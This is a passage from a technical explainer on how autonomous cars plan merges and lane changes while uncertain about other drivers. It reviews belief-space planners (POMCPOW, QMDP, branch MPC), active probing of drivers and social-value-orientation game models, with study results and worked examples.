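where $R$ is the immediate reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $V(b')$ is the value of the belief the car would hold after acting and observing the result. Only the last line contains $b'$, so only a planner of that kind can give an action credit for what it would reveal. The mean planner and QMDP still learn as they drive, because a particle filter updates their belief after every observation, but they never choose an action in order to learn.

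### Searching a tree of futures

On the freeway, the planner has up to ten actions to choose from every 0.75 seconds, and it looks up to 40 steps, or 30 seconds, ahead. That makes about $10^{40}$ sequences of actions, before counting the ways in which other drivers might respond. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) samples a small part of this tree and concentrates on the promising branches. It repeats four stages:

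1. Follow the tree from the present situation, choosing an action at each point, until the path reaches a situation that the search has not yet examined.
2. Add that situation to the tree, using the driver model to simulate how the traffic would get there.
3. Simulate onwards with a simple or random choice of actions to get a rough total reward.
4. Update the average reward of every action along the path.

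In the first stage, the search picks the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the action's average reward so far, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the situation and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried the action there. The constant $c$ sets how much the search explores. Suppose that $c = 1$, that one action has averaged 0.6 over 60 tries and that another has averaged 0.5 over 10. Their scores are 0.87 and 1.15, so the search tries the second action next, because it could still turn out to be better.

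Positions and speeds vary continuously, so two simulations of the same action almost never end in exactly the same situation. If every result became a new branch, the tree would be very wide and only one step deep. The search therefore keeps at most $kN^{\alpha}$ outcomes for an action it has tried $N$ times. With Sunberg and Kochenderfer's values of $k = 4.5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the limit is about 7 outcomes after 100 tries and 9 after 1,000.

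POMCPOW (partially observable Monte Carlo planning with observation widening) adds beliefs to this tree. After each simulated action, it also simulates the sensor readings and stores a set of weighted guesses about the other drivers, which represents the car's belief at that point in the simulated future. As of 2020, nobody had proved that the method converges to the best possible policy.

### Three lane changes within a kilometre

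The car had to make three lane changes within 1,000 metres, with up to ten other cars on the road around it. Sunberg and Kochenderfer counted a run as unsafe if any vehicle braked harder than 4 m/s² or drove slower than 15 m/s. Each planner earned 1 point for reaching the far lane and lost $\lambda$ points for every step with hard braking and another $\lambda$ for every step with slow driving.

Sunberg and Kochenderfer tested five values of the penalty $\lambda$, from 0.5 to 8, running 5,000 simulations at each and plotting success against safety. At 0.5, reaching the lane is worthwhile even if it is certain to cause a hard brake. At 8, ignoring discounting, an attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of causing one is below 12.5%. Testing a range of penalties let them compare planners at equal levels of safety without deciding how much a hard brake should count. They also ran an all-knowing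 planner, with the same search but every driver's true parameters, as an approximate upper bound.

Compared with the assume-normal and noise-only planners, POMCPOW typically either halved the rate of unsafe runs or raised the success rate by 50% in relative terms. The noise-only planner was safe but never exceeded 80% success. The mean planner usually did better than these two, but it was overconfident and often sacrificed safety to reach the lane. QMDP improved on the mean planner, and POMCPOW improved on QMDP only in some kinds of traffic. Sunberg and Kochenderfer attribute this limited gain to the task, in which the car did not need to take otherwise undesirable actions to learn about other drivers.

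In some traffic, raising the safety weight $\lambda$ gave the assume-normal planner or the mean planner more unsafe runs, although hard brakes per kilometre fell. This is probably because the car drove more cautiously and spent longer on the road, which left more time for events that its inaccurate model could not predict. A planner with the wrong model of the drivers around it may therefore be unable to compensate by waiting for a better moment.

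An earlier version of the experiment, *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants*, measured the benefit of knowing the drivers' parameters perfectly. It had no distance limit, and it scored planners by how long they took to reach the far lane and how many hard brakes occurred. When the drivers' parameters were independent and an average of 0.5 hard brakes per run was acceptable, the all-knowing planner took 9 seconds less than the assume-normal planner, a 50% reduction. When both had to finish in an average of 10 seconds, the all-knowing planner had 0.4 fewer hard brakes per run, also a 50% reduction. These figures are an upper limit on how much any estimate of the drivers' parameters could help in that simulation.

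### When one number describes the driver

The gain from a more elaborate planner depended on how closely the eight driver parameters were correlated. Sunberg and Kochenderfer found that when one aggressiveness number fixed all eight, the mean planner, QMDP and POMCPOW all came close to the all-knowing planner, which set the upper bound on performance. When the parameters were independent, QMDP clearly beat the mean planner and POMCPOW clearly beat QMDP, but even POMCPOW fell well short of the all-knowing planner. With a correlation of 0.75, the results were in between.

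The simulated drivers spend most of their time near their desired speed, so a particle filter soon estimates that speed. The filter can't easily estimate how hard a driver will brake for a car that cuts in until one does. Unless braking is linked to desired speed, the planner has to change lanes without knowing how the driver behind will respond, so it helps if its plan allows for that uncertainty.

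*The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants* reports that, when driver parameters were independent, a forerunner of POMCPOW closed about half the gap between the planner that assumes every driver is normal and the upper bound. A planner that acted only on its single most likely guess did little better than the one that assumes every driver is normal. When the parameters were fully linked, both the POMCPOW forerunner and the single-guess planner reached the upper bound.

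The two studies' conclusions seem opposed because they count different methods as advanced planning. The earlier study concludes that advanced planning offers a large benefit when a driver's parameters are correlated. It is referring to estimating the parameters at all, which helps most in that case because one observation reveals a lot about the others. The later study concludes that advanced planners matter most when the parameters are independent. It is referring to planners that carry the remaining uncertainty through the search, and more uncertainty remains when the parameters aren't linked.

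Part of the difference between the mean planner and QMDP may come from their filters. The mean planner tracked a single aggressiveness number in all three kinds of traffic because it performed better that way, while QMDP tracked all eight parameters unless they were fully linked. The comparison uses the best version of each planner, but it does not isolate the benefit of averaging over the belief.

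### Planning for the wrong population

In these tests the planner was given the exact distribution of driver parameters, which an engineer never has. Sunberg and Kochenderfer therefore also tested QMDP and POMCPOW with false assumptions about that distribution. Treating the parameters as independent made performance somewhat worse in traffic where a single number determined all of them, but performance did not collapse at any level of correlation tested.

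How widely drivers varied mattered more. A second test set the real population's range to between 0.2 and 2 times the range in the planner's model. At a factor of 2, desired time gaps ran from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, while the model still covered only 1 to 2 seconds. The planner performed well below the all-knowing planner when the real range was wider than the modelled one, but lost little performance when it was narrower.

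This asymmetry makes sense for a particle filter. If the true time gap is 0.5 seconds and every guess is between 1 and 2 seconds, the filter can't reach the right value however much evidence it gets. A few observations are enough to eliminate the extreme guesses when the range is too wide. Sunberg and Kochenderfer recommend starting with a wider range than the real population is likely to have.

The same reasoning supports including inattentive drivers in the planner's belief. None of the eight parameters represents reaction delay or lapses of attention, so widening their ranges would not produce a driver who fails to notice a merging car. A planner that leaves out inattentive drivers could misjudge a distracted driver, just as the narrow planners misjudged a 0.5-second follower.

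### Drivers who always brake in time

Every driver in both freeway studies is attentive. They follow the IDM and MOBIL with some random variation in acceleration, and the planners use the same formulas in their search. Sunberg and Kochenderfer call the driver model the main weakness of their study because it was designed to reproduce large-scale traffic flow. They also note that it leaves out drivers' changing intentions.

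Crashes can't happen in the simulator either, because it removes any action that would lead the autonomous car into one, and the other drivers always brake in time. Sunberg and Kochenderfer chose this partly because they could not find a suitable model of how drivers behave just before a collision, and partly because a real car would probably have a separate system for preventing crashes. Hard braking is therefore used as a proxy for danger. If the driver behind were looking at a phone, what the simulator records as a hard brake could be a collision.

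Using braking as a substitute measure of safety also affects how useful a good estimate appears to be. Under the IDM, an aggressive driver brakes much less than a timid one when a car pulls in close ahead, so cutting in front of the aggressive driver counts as safer. Some of the advantage of knowing drivers' dispositions may therefore come from choosing to pull in ahead of aggressive drivers, which few people would recommend on a real freeway.

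These studies are good evidence about planning methods because all the planners faced the same traffic, but weaker evidence about how many unsafe events a belief-aware planner would prevent on real roads.

### Merging with an estimated cooperation level

Kruse and colleagues tested POMCPOW on a merge from a ramp, using a particle filter to estimate whether the driver behind would cooperate. They ran 500 trials for each strategy, half with a fully cooperative driver and half with one who ignored the merging car. They also tried planners with a fixed assumption about the driver, and a car that followed a randomized IDM and did not consider cooperation at all. The table shows how often each strategy led to a hard brake:

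| Strategy | Cooperative driver | Uncooperative driver |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate cooperation from motion | 0% | 0% |
| Assume the driver never cooperates | 0% | 0% |
| Assume the driver always cooperates | 0.4% | 65.2% |
| Follow the randomized IDM | 4.0% | 100% |

Wrongly assuming cooperation is clearly dangerous here. But the table does not show that estimating cooperation is better than always assuming the worst, because both strategies had perfect records. With cooperative drivers, the pessimistic planner also merged sooner than the planners that counted on them to yield, because it assumed no help and accelerated into the gap ahead of the other car.

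That worked because the autonomous car in Kruse and colleagues' trials always started slightly ahead of the other one, and drivers in the Cooperative IDM never speed up to block a merging car. Racing ahead of a driver who does speed up could be dangerous. A test in which pessimism had a serious downside, such as missing the merge, would better show the value of the estimate.

Arbabi and colleagues ran a harder comparison on 100 random merges with four to seven vehicles. Their planner used tree search with a neural network that formed the belief and predicted the traffic. They compared it with QMDP, an assume-normal planner, a tree search that could not learn about individual drivers, an all-knowing planner, and a rule of merging only into large gaps.

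The rule never caused a safety violation, but it took the longest to merge. The search that could not learn was also slow, even with more computation. With only 16 rounds of search per decision, every searching planner except the assume-normal one kept violations below 5% of runs, and the neural-network planner had none. The neural-network planner also merged nearly as quickly as the all-knowing planner.

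The assume-normal planner's average reward fell when it searched for more than 16 rounds, perhaps because a longer search optimized its plan more thoroughly for the normal drivers it assumed rather than the drivers actually on the road.

QMDP performed almost as well as the neural-network planner, which outperformed it only slightly as the number of rounds increased. Arbabi and colleagues concluded that, on average, acting to gain information brought no significant advantage in this merge. This agrees with the freeway results, in which the car learned much of what it needed without taking actions for that purpose.

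The training data contained no near-collisions, so the network predicted them badly and sometimes treated disastrous manoeuvres as reasonable. Arbabi and colleagues added a penalty for getting too close to the car behind, which kept the planner away from situations missing from the data. Their data also came from a traffic simulator. They describe some simulated drivers as inattentive to the merging car, but whether a driver in the test responds depends on aggressiveness and arrival times, not on where the driver is looking.

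### One opening move and several continuations

Tree search chooses from a short list of actions. Model predictive control (MPC) calculates a smooth sequence of accelerations for the next few seconds, carries out the first one, then replans from the new situation. Standard MPC makes a single plan, which has to suit whatever the other driver does. Branch MPC makes one opening plan followed by a separate continuation for each of the other driver's likely responses.

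Oliveira, Nair and Wahlberg (2023), in *Interaction and Decision Making-aware Motion Planning using Branch Model Predictive Control*, choose the plans that minimize

$$\sum_j P_j\,J_j,$$

where $P_j$ is the probability of response $j$ and $J_j$ is the cost of the car's plan if that response occurs. The plans must all be identical until the driver has chosen a response and the car has had time to recognize it. Each one must also be safe for its own response, so the shared opening cannot commit the car to a move that only a cooperative driver would make safe.

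Oliveira and colleagues first tested the idea on a traffic light whose colour the car could not see until it got closer. A robust planner assumed the light was red and slowed down every time. A contingency planner drove as if the light were green while staying able to make an emergency stop, so it braked abruptly whenever the light turned out to be red. The branch planner slowed a little in advance. Its average cost was lower than the robust planner's at every probability of a red light, and lower than the contingency planner's when a red light was likely.

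In a merge, the other driver might speed up, hold their speed or slow down. The branch planner prepared to merge ahead if the driver slowed and behind otherwise, while the robust planner merged behind in every case. This example covers a single planning cycle, so it does not show how often the difference matters.

Branch MPC resembles QMDP with a more realistic delay. QMDP assumes that the car will know the answer after one step, while Oliveira and colleagues' planner assumes that it will know at a set time after the driver decides. Neither method counts the benefit of an action that would bring the answer sooner. The length of the delay can change the decision. In the earlier example, knowing the driver's type would be worth an average of 6.8 points, and dropping back at once is worth 2. If the car had more ramp and lost 1 point for each second it waited, waiting would be better than dropping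 back only if the answer came within 4.8 seconds.

The branching time is therefore an important setting. *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) calls it the decision postponing time, because until then the car follows a plan that satisfies the constraints of every scenario. Setting it too late makes the car drive almost as cautiously as a robust planner would, while setting it too early makes the plan rely on information the car may not have in time.

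*Parallel Branch Model Predictive Control on GPUs* (2025) notes that the number of continuations also grows quickly with more cars or branching points. If each of two drivers can respond in three ways, there are 9 combinations, and a second round of responses brings the total to 81. The planner in *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* limits this growth by branching only during the first few steps and following a single continuation from each branch after that.

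### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* compares several of these approaches on a simulated ramp, with 300 cautious and 300 aggressive drivers for each planner. The cost in the table combines control effort with how far the car strays from its intended motion, and lower is better:

| Planner | Merged in front | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 1.0% | 579 |
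| Branch, driver does not react to the car | 4.6% | 315 |
| Branch, driver reacts | 24.6% | 110 |
| Branch, driver reacts, belief carried forward | 43.0% | 69 |

No planner caused a collision. Predicting that the other driver would react at all gave the largest proportional reduction, cutting the branch planner's cost by 65%. Carrying the belief forward then cut the remaining cost by 37%. This second change closely matches the difference between the noise-only planner and POMCPOW, because the planner in the third row assigns the driver a random type at each branching point. Half the drivers sped up in response to the merging car, so a planner that merged only in front of the cautious ones could have done so in at most 50% of runs.

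As in the freeway studies, the planners used the same driver model that generated the traffic, and that model contained only two types of driver. They also planned only 0.75 seconds ahead, so the results provide little evidence about manoeuvres that need longer preparation.

QMDP remains in use because it is easy to compute quickly. *Vec-QMDP* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) samples many possible futures from the belief and searches each one separately after the first action. The searches are independent, so a processor can run them in parallel. The planner built search trees 227 to 1,073 times faster than a leading serial planner and outperformed the best learned planners on nuPlan, a large driving benchmark. It chooses among nine manoeuvres of 2 seconds each and looks 8 seconds ahead.

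That speed comes with the restriction that, within each sampled future, the other cars follow fixed paths whatever the autonomous car does. This matters on a ramp because the search can include a future in which a driver happens to slow down, but not one in which the driver slows down because the autonomous car has signalled. The belief is also about where the other cars will go rather than what their drivers are like, so the benchmark results do not measure how much estimating disposition helps.

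*Dual Control for Interactive Autonomous Merging with Model Predictive Diffusion* (Knaup, D'sa and colleagues, 2025) moved the comparison from simulation to small model cars. The autonomous car had about 15 metres to join a lane with two other cars, and had to estimate which of them would let it in. A person made the yielding car drop back only when the autonomous car tried to merge directly ahead of it. Two planners that predicted how their estimate would change merged in all 12 of their trials. A planner that updated its estimate while driving, but planned as if the estimate would stay the same, merged in 7 out of 12.

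Chance is an unlikely explanation, despite the small number of trials. If the three planners were equally good, the passive one would have all five failures in only about one in 480 experiments. Because a person controlled the friendly car, it did not follow the planner's driver model exactly. But that person had been instructed when to yield, so the result does not measure how well the planner would handle ordinary drivers.

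The advantage here is much larger than in Arbabi and colleagues' merge, where QMDP nearly matched a planner that carried its belief forward. The two tests used different passive planners, but the bigger difference is probably in how the car could learn about other drivers. On Arbabi and colleagues' ramp, it could learn much simply by approaching. On Knaup and colleagues' track, it could identify the friendly car only by trying to merge in front of it, so a planner that did not account for the value of information often reached the end of the road before merging.

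## Should the car provoke a reaction to find out who it is dealing with?

On Knaup and colleagues' test track, the car had to start merging to identify the driver who would let it in. Engineers call it active information gathering, or probing, when a car chooses a manoeuvre partly to learn from the other driver's reaction. A car waiting at a junction can probe by inching forward. An attentive driver on the crossing road should slow down, while one looking at a phone will keep the same speed. If the car stays still, neither driver has much reason to change speed, so the car learns very little about which kind is approaching.

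### Putting a value on a reaction

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, turned this idea into a reward that a planner can maximize. It uses entropy, which measures how uncertain a belief is. If $b(\phi)$ is the probability that the driver is of type $\phi$, the entropy is

$$H(b) = -\sum_{\phi} b(\phi)\log b(\phi).$$

With two types and logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 1 bit when the types are equally likely and 0 when the car is certain. The reward for each step is the fall in entropy plus a weighted score for ordinary driving:

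$$r = H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1}) + \lambda\, r_{\text{goal}}.$$

The driving score $r_{\text{goal}}$ includes avoiding collisions, and a larger $\lambda$ makes the car less willing to probe.

The car has to act before it sees the reaction, so it averages over the possible reactions. As an invented example, suppose the other driver is equally likely to be attentive or distracted. If the car inches forward, an attentive driver slows down 90% of the time and a distracted one 20% of the time. If it waits, an attentive driver slows down 30% of the time and a distracted one 20% of the time.

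| Action | Reaction | Chance of reaction | Belief that driver is attentive | Entropy afterwards (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inch forward | Slows | 55% | 82% | 0.68 |
| Inch forward | Holds speed | 45% | 11% | 0.50 |
| Wait | Slows | 25% | 60% | 0.97 |
| Wait | Holds speed | 75% | 47% | 1.00 |

Entropy starts at 1 bit. It falls to an average of 0.60 bits if the car inches forward and 0.99 bits if it waits, so the expected gains are 0.40 and 0.01 bits. If inching forward also lowers the driving score by 0.3 points, its total at $\lambda = 1$ is 0.10, compared with 0.01 for waiting, so the car inches forward. At $\lambda = 2$, the total for inching forward drops to −0.20, so the car waits.

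The car has less reason to probe as it becomes more certain. If it is already 95% sure the driver is attentive, inching forward gains only 0.09 bits on average, which is no longer enough to justify the move at $\lambda = 1$. A surprising reaction can still make the car less certain. If this driver holds their speed, the car's belief that they are attentive drops from 95% to 70%, and the entropy rises from 0.29 to 0.88 bits.

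Sadigh and colleagues' planner predicts reactions by giving each type of driver a reward function and calculating the driver's best response to the car's planned motion. This assumes that the driver knows the planned motion in advance, which is unlikely if the driver is inattentive.

### Eight drivers and a phone game

Sadigh and colleagues learned a reward function for an ordinary driver from demonstrations in a driving simulator. They then reduced its weight on avoiding collisions to represent a distracted driver. They compared the probing planner with a passive one, which avoided collisions and updated its belief from whatever the driver happened to do. The test used three scenarios:

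| Scenario | Probe | Typical reaction of attentive drivers | What the car did with distracted drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring motorway lanes | Nudge into the driver's lane | Kept a larger distance | Moved back to its own lane |
| Same motorway lane | Brake in front of the driver | Kept a larger distance | Braked less |
| Junction | Inch forward | Slowed and did not cross | Stopped, and even backed up to make room |

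The eight participants were aged 21 to 26 and had at least two years' driving experience. They used a steering wheel and pedals in a two-dimensional simulator. Each drove against both planners, once while paying attention to the road and once while playing a game on a phone.

Averaged across both planners, the software gave "attentive" a probability of 0.66 when drivers were attentive and 0.34 when they were distracted, so it could tell the two conditions apart. Probing helped it do so. The probing planner gave "attentive" a higher probability than the passive planner when drivers were attentive, and a lower one when they were distracted.

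The reported differences are highly statistically significant, but the analysis included time as a variable and seems to have counted many moments from each drive. It can't show how well the result extends beyond eight young adults. Participants also played the game throughout the distracted drives, whereas a driver on a real road may look down for only a second or two. The model, like SUMMIT, also had no aggressive type, so it could have misclassified a driver who refused to give way as distracted.

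Sadigh and colleagues list several limitations. Their planner was not quite fast enough to run in real time, accurate reward functions for each type of driver may be hard to obtain, and they had not tested whether people would accept being probed. They also note that estimating the driver's state is not the car's real goal. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) addressed that last point in a longer follow-up, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, and reported that probing also made the car's driving more efficient.

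### Would ordinary driving reveal enough?

The car does not need to provoke a reaction if drivers reveal their dispositions anyway, as they largely did in Arbabi and colleagues' simulated merge. Passive observation works less well when the autonomous car is preventing the other driver from doing what they want.

*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) simulates a driver who wants to travel at 25 m/s but is following an autonomous car that starts at 20 m/s. After 50 seconds, an autonomous car that only watched estimated the driver's desired speed at 19.86 m/s, because it mistook the blocked driver's actual speed for the desired one. A car that alternated 5 seconds of watching with 5 seconds of probing estimated 23.56 m/s.

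The simulated driver followed the IDM, so probing helped by disrupting the steady following that hides a driver's desired speed. At 20 m/s, a car travels a kilometre in 50 seconds, so this kind of probing suits a car that shares the road with the same driver for some time, not a car nearing the end of a ramp.

### Probing only when the answer matters

An entropy reward gives the car credit for information even when the car can't use it. If a lorry will block the junction for the next ten seconds, the car still gets credit for the 0.40 bits it gains by inching forward. The exploratory action in *Active Altruism Learning and Information Sufficiency for Autonomous Driving* (2021) likewise gathers information about the other driver without pursuing the car's own objective.

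Hu and Fisac (2022), in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, removed the separate reward for information. Their planner simulates how its belief would change after different reactions but scores only the driving that follows, so it probes only when the information is expected to improve the rest of the drive. POMCPOW edged over in the earlier merging example for the same reason. They also replaced the two driver types with a continuum, in which each driver's behaviour is a blend of a focused driver who makes room and a distracted one who doesn't.

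They ran 100 simulated trials for each setting of each planner. Their planner consistently drove more efficiently than one with a carefully tuned information reward, and both had lower collision rates than planners that did not probe. They report only that their planner's collision rate stayed below 15% at its least cautious setting. The planner would need to be much faster to run in a real car, because each decision took an average of 0.48 seconds with one other road user and 4.03 seconds with three, while the simulation advanced in steps of 0.2 seconds.

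A probe can also move the car towards its goal. In one simulated merge, Zhu and colleagues' planner accelerated on the ramp before it had established whether the other driver was cautious or aggressive. It lost some short-term performance by doing so, but the driver yielded, which identified them as cautious.

Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, kept an information term and linked it to the car's safety margin. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the car's estimate of the driver's trait, they define clarity as

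$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}.$$

The planner incurs a penalty proportional to $1-\beta$ and adds a buffer proportional to $\sigma^2$ to its safety margin, so the car is most cautious when it is most uncertain about the other driver. If the variance falls from 1 to 0.25, clarity rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the buffer shrinks by three-quarters.

In 1,000 simulated merges and junction crossings, this planner had 13 collisions, compared with 31 for a reimplementation of Sadigh and colleagues' method. In a separate test, a version with a fixed safety margin had the fewest collisions (0.5% of runs, against 0.9% for the full planner) but took 7.9 seconds on average instead of 5.6. Shrinking the margin thus seems to save time but make collisions somewhat more likely. The added risk could be greater with real drivers, because the simulated driver's trait never changed, whereas a real driver may look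 down just after the car has confidently judged them attentive and shrunk the margin.

### The danger of testing someone who isn't looking

The drivers a probe is meant to detect are the least able to respond to it safely. Suppose an autonomous car and a distracted driver 25 metres behind it are both travelling at 25 m/s. If the car slows by 2 m/s over one second, the gap is still 24 metres, and a driver who doesn't react will hit the car 12 seconds later. If it slows by 8 m/s over two seconds, the gap is 17 metres and the driver has only 2.1 seconds to avoid a crash. The harder braking is a better test, because an attentive driver would almost certainly react, but it is also far more likely to cause a crash.

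Sadigh and colleagues reply that the planner's objective still includes avoiding collisions while it probes, which is why it backed off from distracted drivers. This is only a partial answer, because the car backs off once its belief has shifted, and by then it has already moved into the driver's lane or slowed down in front of them.

*Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu, 2026) added an explicit limit on risk. For each way the driver might respond, its planner simulates many outcomes and averages the penalties for the worst few. It rejects any probe for which that average is too high. The planner completed 96% of 500 simulated merges, averaging 2.0 seconds each, compared with 82% and 6.8 seconds for Wang, Lyu and Dolan's 2023 method.

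The car still crashed in some dense, fast traffic, where it had little room for a useful probe and could misjudge an aggressive driver. Chakravarty and colleagues simulated drivers who responded predictably to the car's probes, so their results provide little evidence about drivers who fail to notice one.

A stricter rule would allow only probes that cause no collision even if the other driver never reacts. For example, the car could inch forward while still short of the crossing driver's path, or edge towards the lane line without leaving its lane. This rule would exclude some of the most informative probes, but it would not depend on the car's estimate of the other driver being correct.

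### How drivers take it

A probe can change the disposition it is meant to measure. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that a defensive driver might become more aggressive when probed, although their planner treats the driver's type as fixed. Suppose a driver who would have yielded resents the nudge and closes the gap. The car concludes that the driver is aggressive, which helps it predict this merge but misrepresents how the driver would have behaved if left alone. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, describes a similar problem in cars that question their own drivers, and lists as unresolved how to separate the behaviour that questioning reveals from the behaviour it induces.

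Recent simulator studies suggest that provoking a reaction could irritate other drivers. Kitahara, Saeki and Shidoji (2025), in *Behavioral and Psychological Responses of Drivers to Lane-Change Intrusions Ahead*, found that drivers were reluctant to accept a lane change when the other car put pressure on them or moved unnaturally. They recommend that automated cars leave ample gaps and show their next move on an external display. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), participants complained about an automated car's abrupt speed changes and unclear intentions during merges. One said that the car "didn't know what he wanted to do". A car that nudges forward and then retreats could easily give the same impression.

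An attentive driver may also mistake a probe, such as the car slowing down to test their attention, for permission to go. In *Nudging human drivers via implicit communication by automated vehicles*, 19 people in a simulator decided whether to turn left in front of an oncoming automated car. The car briefly slowing down before returning to its original speed affected their decisions.

Unlike the participants in these studies, drivers on a public road have not agreed to be tested. The usual defence is that people already probe one another, and some evidence supports this. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pride and Prejudice*, modelled 40 recorded lane changes and gave each driver in the model a preference for actions that would reveal what the other driver wanted. Removing this preference raised the average error in predicting mandatory lane changes from 1.46 to 1.57 metres. However, the preference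 averaged close to zero and varied widely between drivers, so some people seem to seek this information while others avoid it.

That defence works best for a manoeuvre the car needs to make anyway, such as edging towards a gap it must enter. It is much weaker when the car brakes in front of someone only to see whether they are paying attention.

Drivers may also react differently to an automated car than to a human-driven one. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) used recordings from Waymo's automated cars in US cities. Drivers who cut in front of the automated car accepted a median gap of 7.58 metres, about 2 metres less than in front of a human-driven car. This may be partly because the automated car leaves more room ahead of it for others to cut in. But if people do behave more boldly around automated cars, a planner trained on human traffic will underestimate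 that boldness.

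## What changes when the other driver responds to the car's plans?

The driver beside the on-ramp is also trying to predict what the autonomous car will do. A driver who expects it to back off has little reason to make room, but even an impatient driver may slow down if they think it will merge whatever happens.

The IDM does not represent what a driver expects the autonomous car to do, so a driver who expects it to give way behaves exactly like one who expects it to go. In the Cooperative IDM, the driver reacts to a merging car, but only to its estimated arrival time. Some planners leave out even that reaction, because they forecast the other car's path and keep the forecast fixed while they choose their own. He, Dong and Li (2025), in *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model*, call this "predict then plan" and object that it misses how each driver's action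 prompts the other's.

### A merge as a game

Game theory models each player as choosing the best action given what the other is likely to do. Suppose the autonomous car can go or wait, and the driver can yield or press on. The table gives invented delays in seconds, with the autonomous car's delay first and the driver's second:

| | Driver yields | Driver presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **Car goes** | 0, 2 | 10, 1 |
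| **Car waits** | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

If the car goes and the driver doesn't yield, the car has to abort the merge and loses 10 seconds. If the car waits and the driver yields, both lose time hesitating. A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own choice.

Suppose the driver cares as much about a second of the car's delay as about a second of their own, while the car minimises only its own delay. If the car goes, their combined delay is 2 seconds when the driver yields and 1 + 10 = 11 seconds when the driver presses on. If the car waits, the combined delay is 3 + 3 = 6 seconds when the driver yields and 0 + 8 = 8 seconds when the driver presses on. The driver therefore yields either way, and the only equilibrium is for the car to go and the driver to yield.

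A driver who gives the car's delay no weight does better by pressing on whatever the car does, losing 1 second instead of 2 if the car goes and none instead of 3 if it waits. The car's best reply is to wait, which delays it by 8 seconds instead of 10. If the driver gives the car's delay a weight between 0.1 and 0.6, the driver does better by yielding if the car goes and pressing on if it waits. Both outcomes are then equilibria, so the delays don't determine who goes first.

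### Social value orientation

Psychologists describe how much weight a person gives to other people's outcomes by an angle, the social value orientation (SVO). If $u_{\text{own}}$ is the driver's own utility and $u_{\text{other}}$ is the other driver's, a driver with angle $\varphi$ tries to maximize

$$U = \cos(\varphi)\,u_{\text{own}} + \sin(\varphi)\,u_{\text{other}}.$$

In the merging example, utility is delay with a minus sign:

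| Angle | Weight on own utility | Weight on other's utility | Usual label | Equilibrium in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | Egoistic | Car waits, driver presses on |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | Prosocial | Car goes, driver yields |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | Altruistic | Car goes, driver yields |

The relative weight on the other driver's delay is $\tan\varphi$, so both equilibria exist when $\varphi$ is between about 6° and 31°. A negative $\varphi$ describes a competitive driver, who gains from the other's loss, much as a negative politeness factor does in MOBIL.

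Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) applied this measure to driving in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*. They modelled a merge as a game in which every driver has an SVO angle. They first used recorded driving to work out what drivers value, such as progress and comfort. To estimate a driver's angle, their software predicts the path the driver would take at each candidate angle, then gives more weight to the angles whose paths are closest to the real one. They tested the model on 92 on-ramp merges in the NGSIM highway recordings.

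The table compares prediction errors with a baseline in which each driver treats the others as moving obstacles that keep to their lanes:

| Model | Squared position error, relative to baseline |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.000 |
| Game, all drivers egoistic | 0.947 |
| Game, best fixed angle for each interaction | 0.821 |
| Game, angle re-estimated during the merge | 0.753 |

The 25% gain comes mostly from the angles, since the game alone contributes about 5%. Because the measure is squared error, the typical error in metres falls by about 13%. Schwarting and colleagues also learned what drivers value from NGSIM, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model would transfer to other roads.

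The estimated angle can change within seconds, more than a personality trait would. In one recorded merge, the driver in the main lane looked egoistic after 2 seconds and more prosocial after 5, when they dropped back to let the other car in. Once it had merged, they closed the gap and looked egoistic again. The angle may largely describe what the driver is doing at that moment, which would make it useful for predicting the next second or two but a weak guide to how they will treat the next car. Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers they merged among. This could reflect the pressure of a lane about to end, since the same person may be on the ramp one day and in the main lane the next.

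The evidence also arrives late. In a simulated merge with a driver whose true angle was 80°, the estimate stayed uncertain until the autonomous car neared the end of its lane and the two cars began to affect each other. A planner that has to decide earlier must rely on its starting belief. Schwarting and colleagues cite laboratory tests that class about half of people as prosocial and 40% as individualistic, but the tests had people divide rewards rather than drive.

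Concern for others can also make a game behave strangely. Calderone and Oishi (2024), in *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria*, showed that even simple games can have equilibria that grow without limit as the players' angles change. For an invented example, let two drivers slow down by $u_1$ and $u_2$ metres per second, and let driver $i$ have the cost

$$J_i = \tfrac{1}{2}u_i^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}u_1u_2 - u_i,$$

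so that slowing down is more worthwhile when the other driver does it too. If each also gives the other's cost a weight $w$, both slow by $2/(1-w)$ at equilibrium. That is 2 m/s for two egoists, 4 m/s at $w = 0.5$ and 20 m/s at $w = 0.9$. At $w = 1$, which is an angle of 45°, there is no equilibrium, because each driver always wants to slow a little more than the other. Real drivers would stop being polite long before that, but a planner using this model would predict absurd braking.

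### Selfish drivers and aggressive drivers

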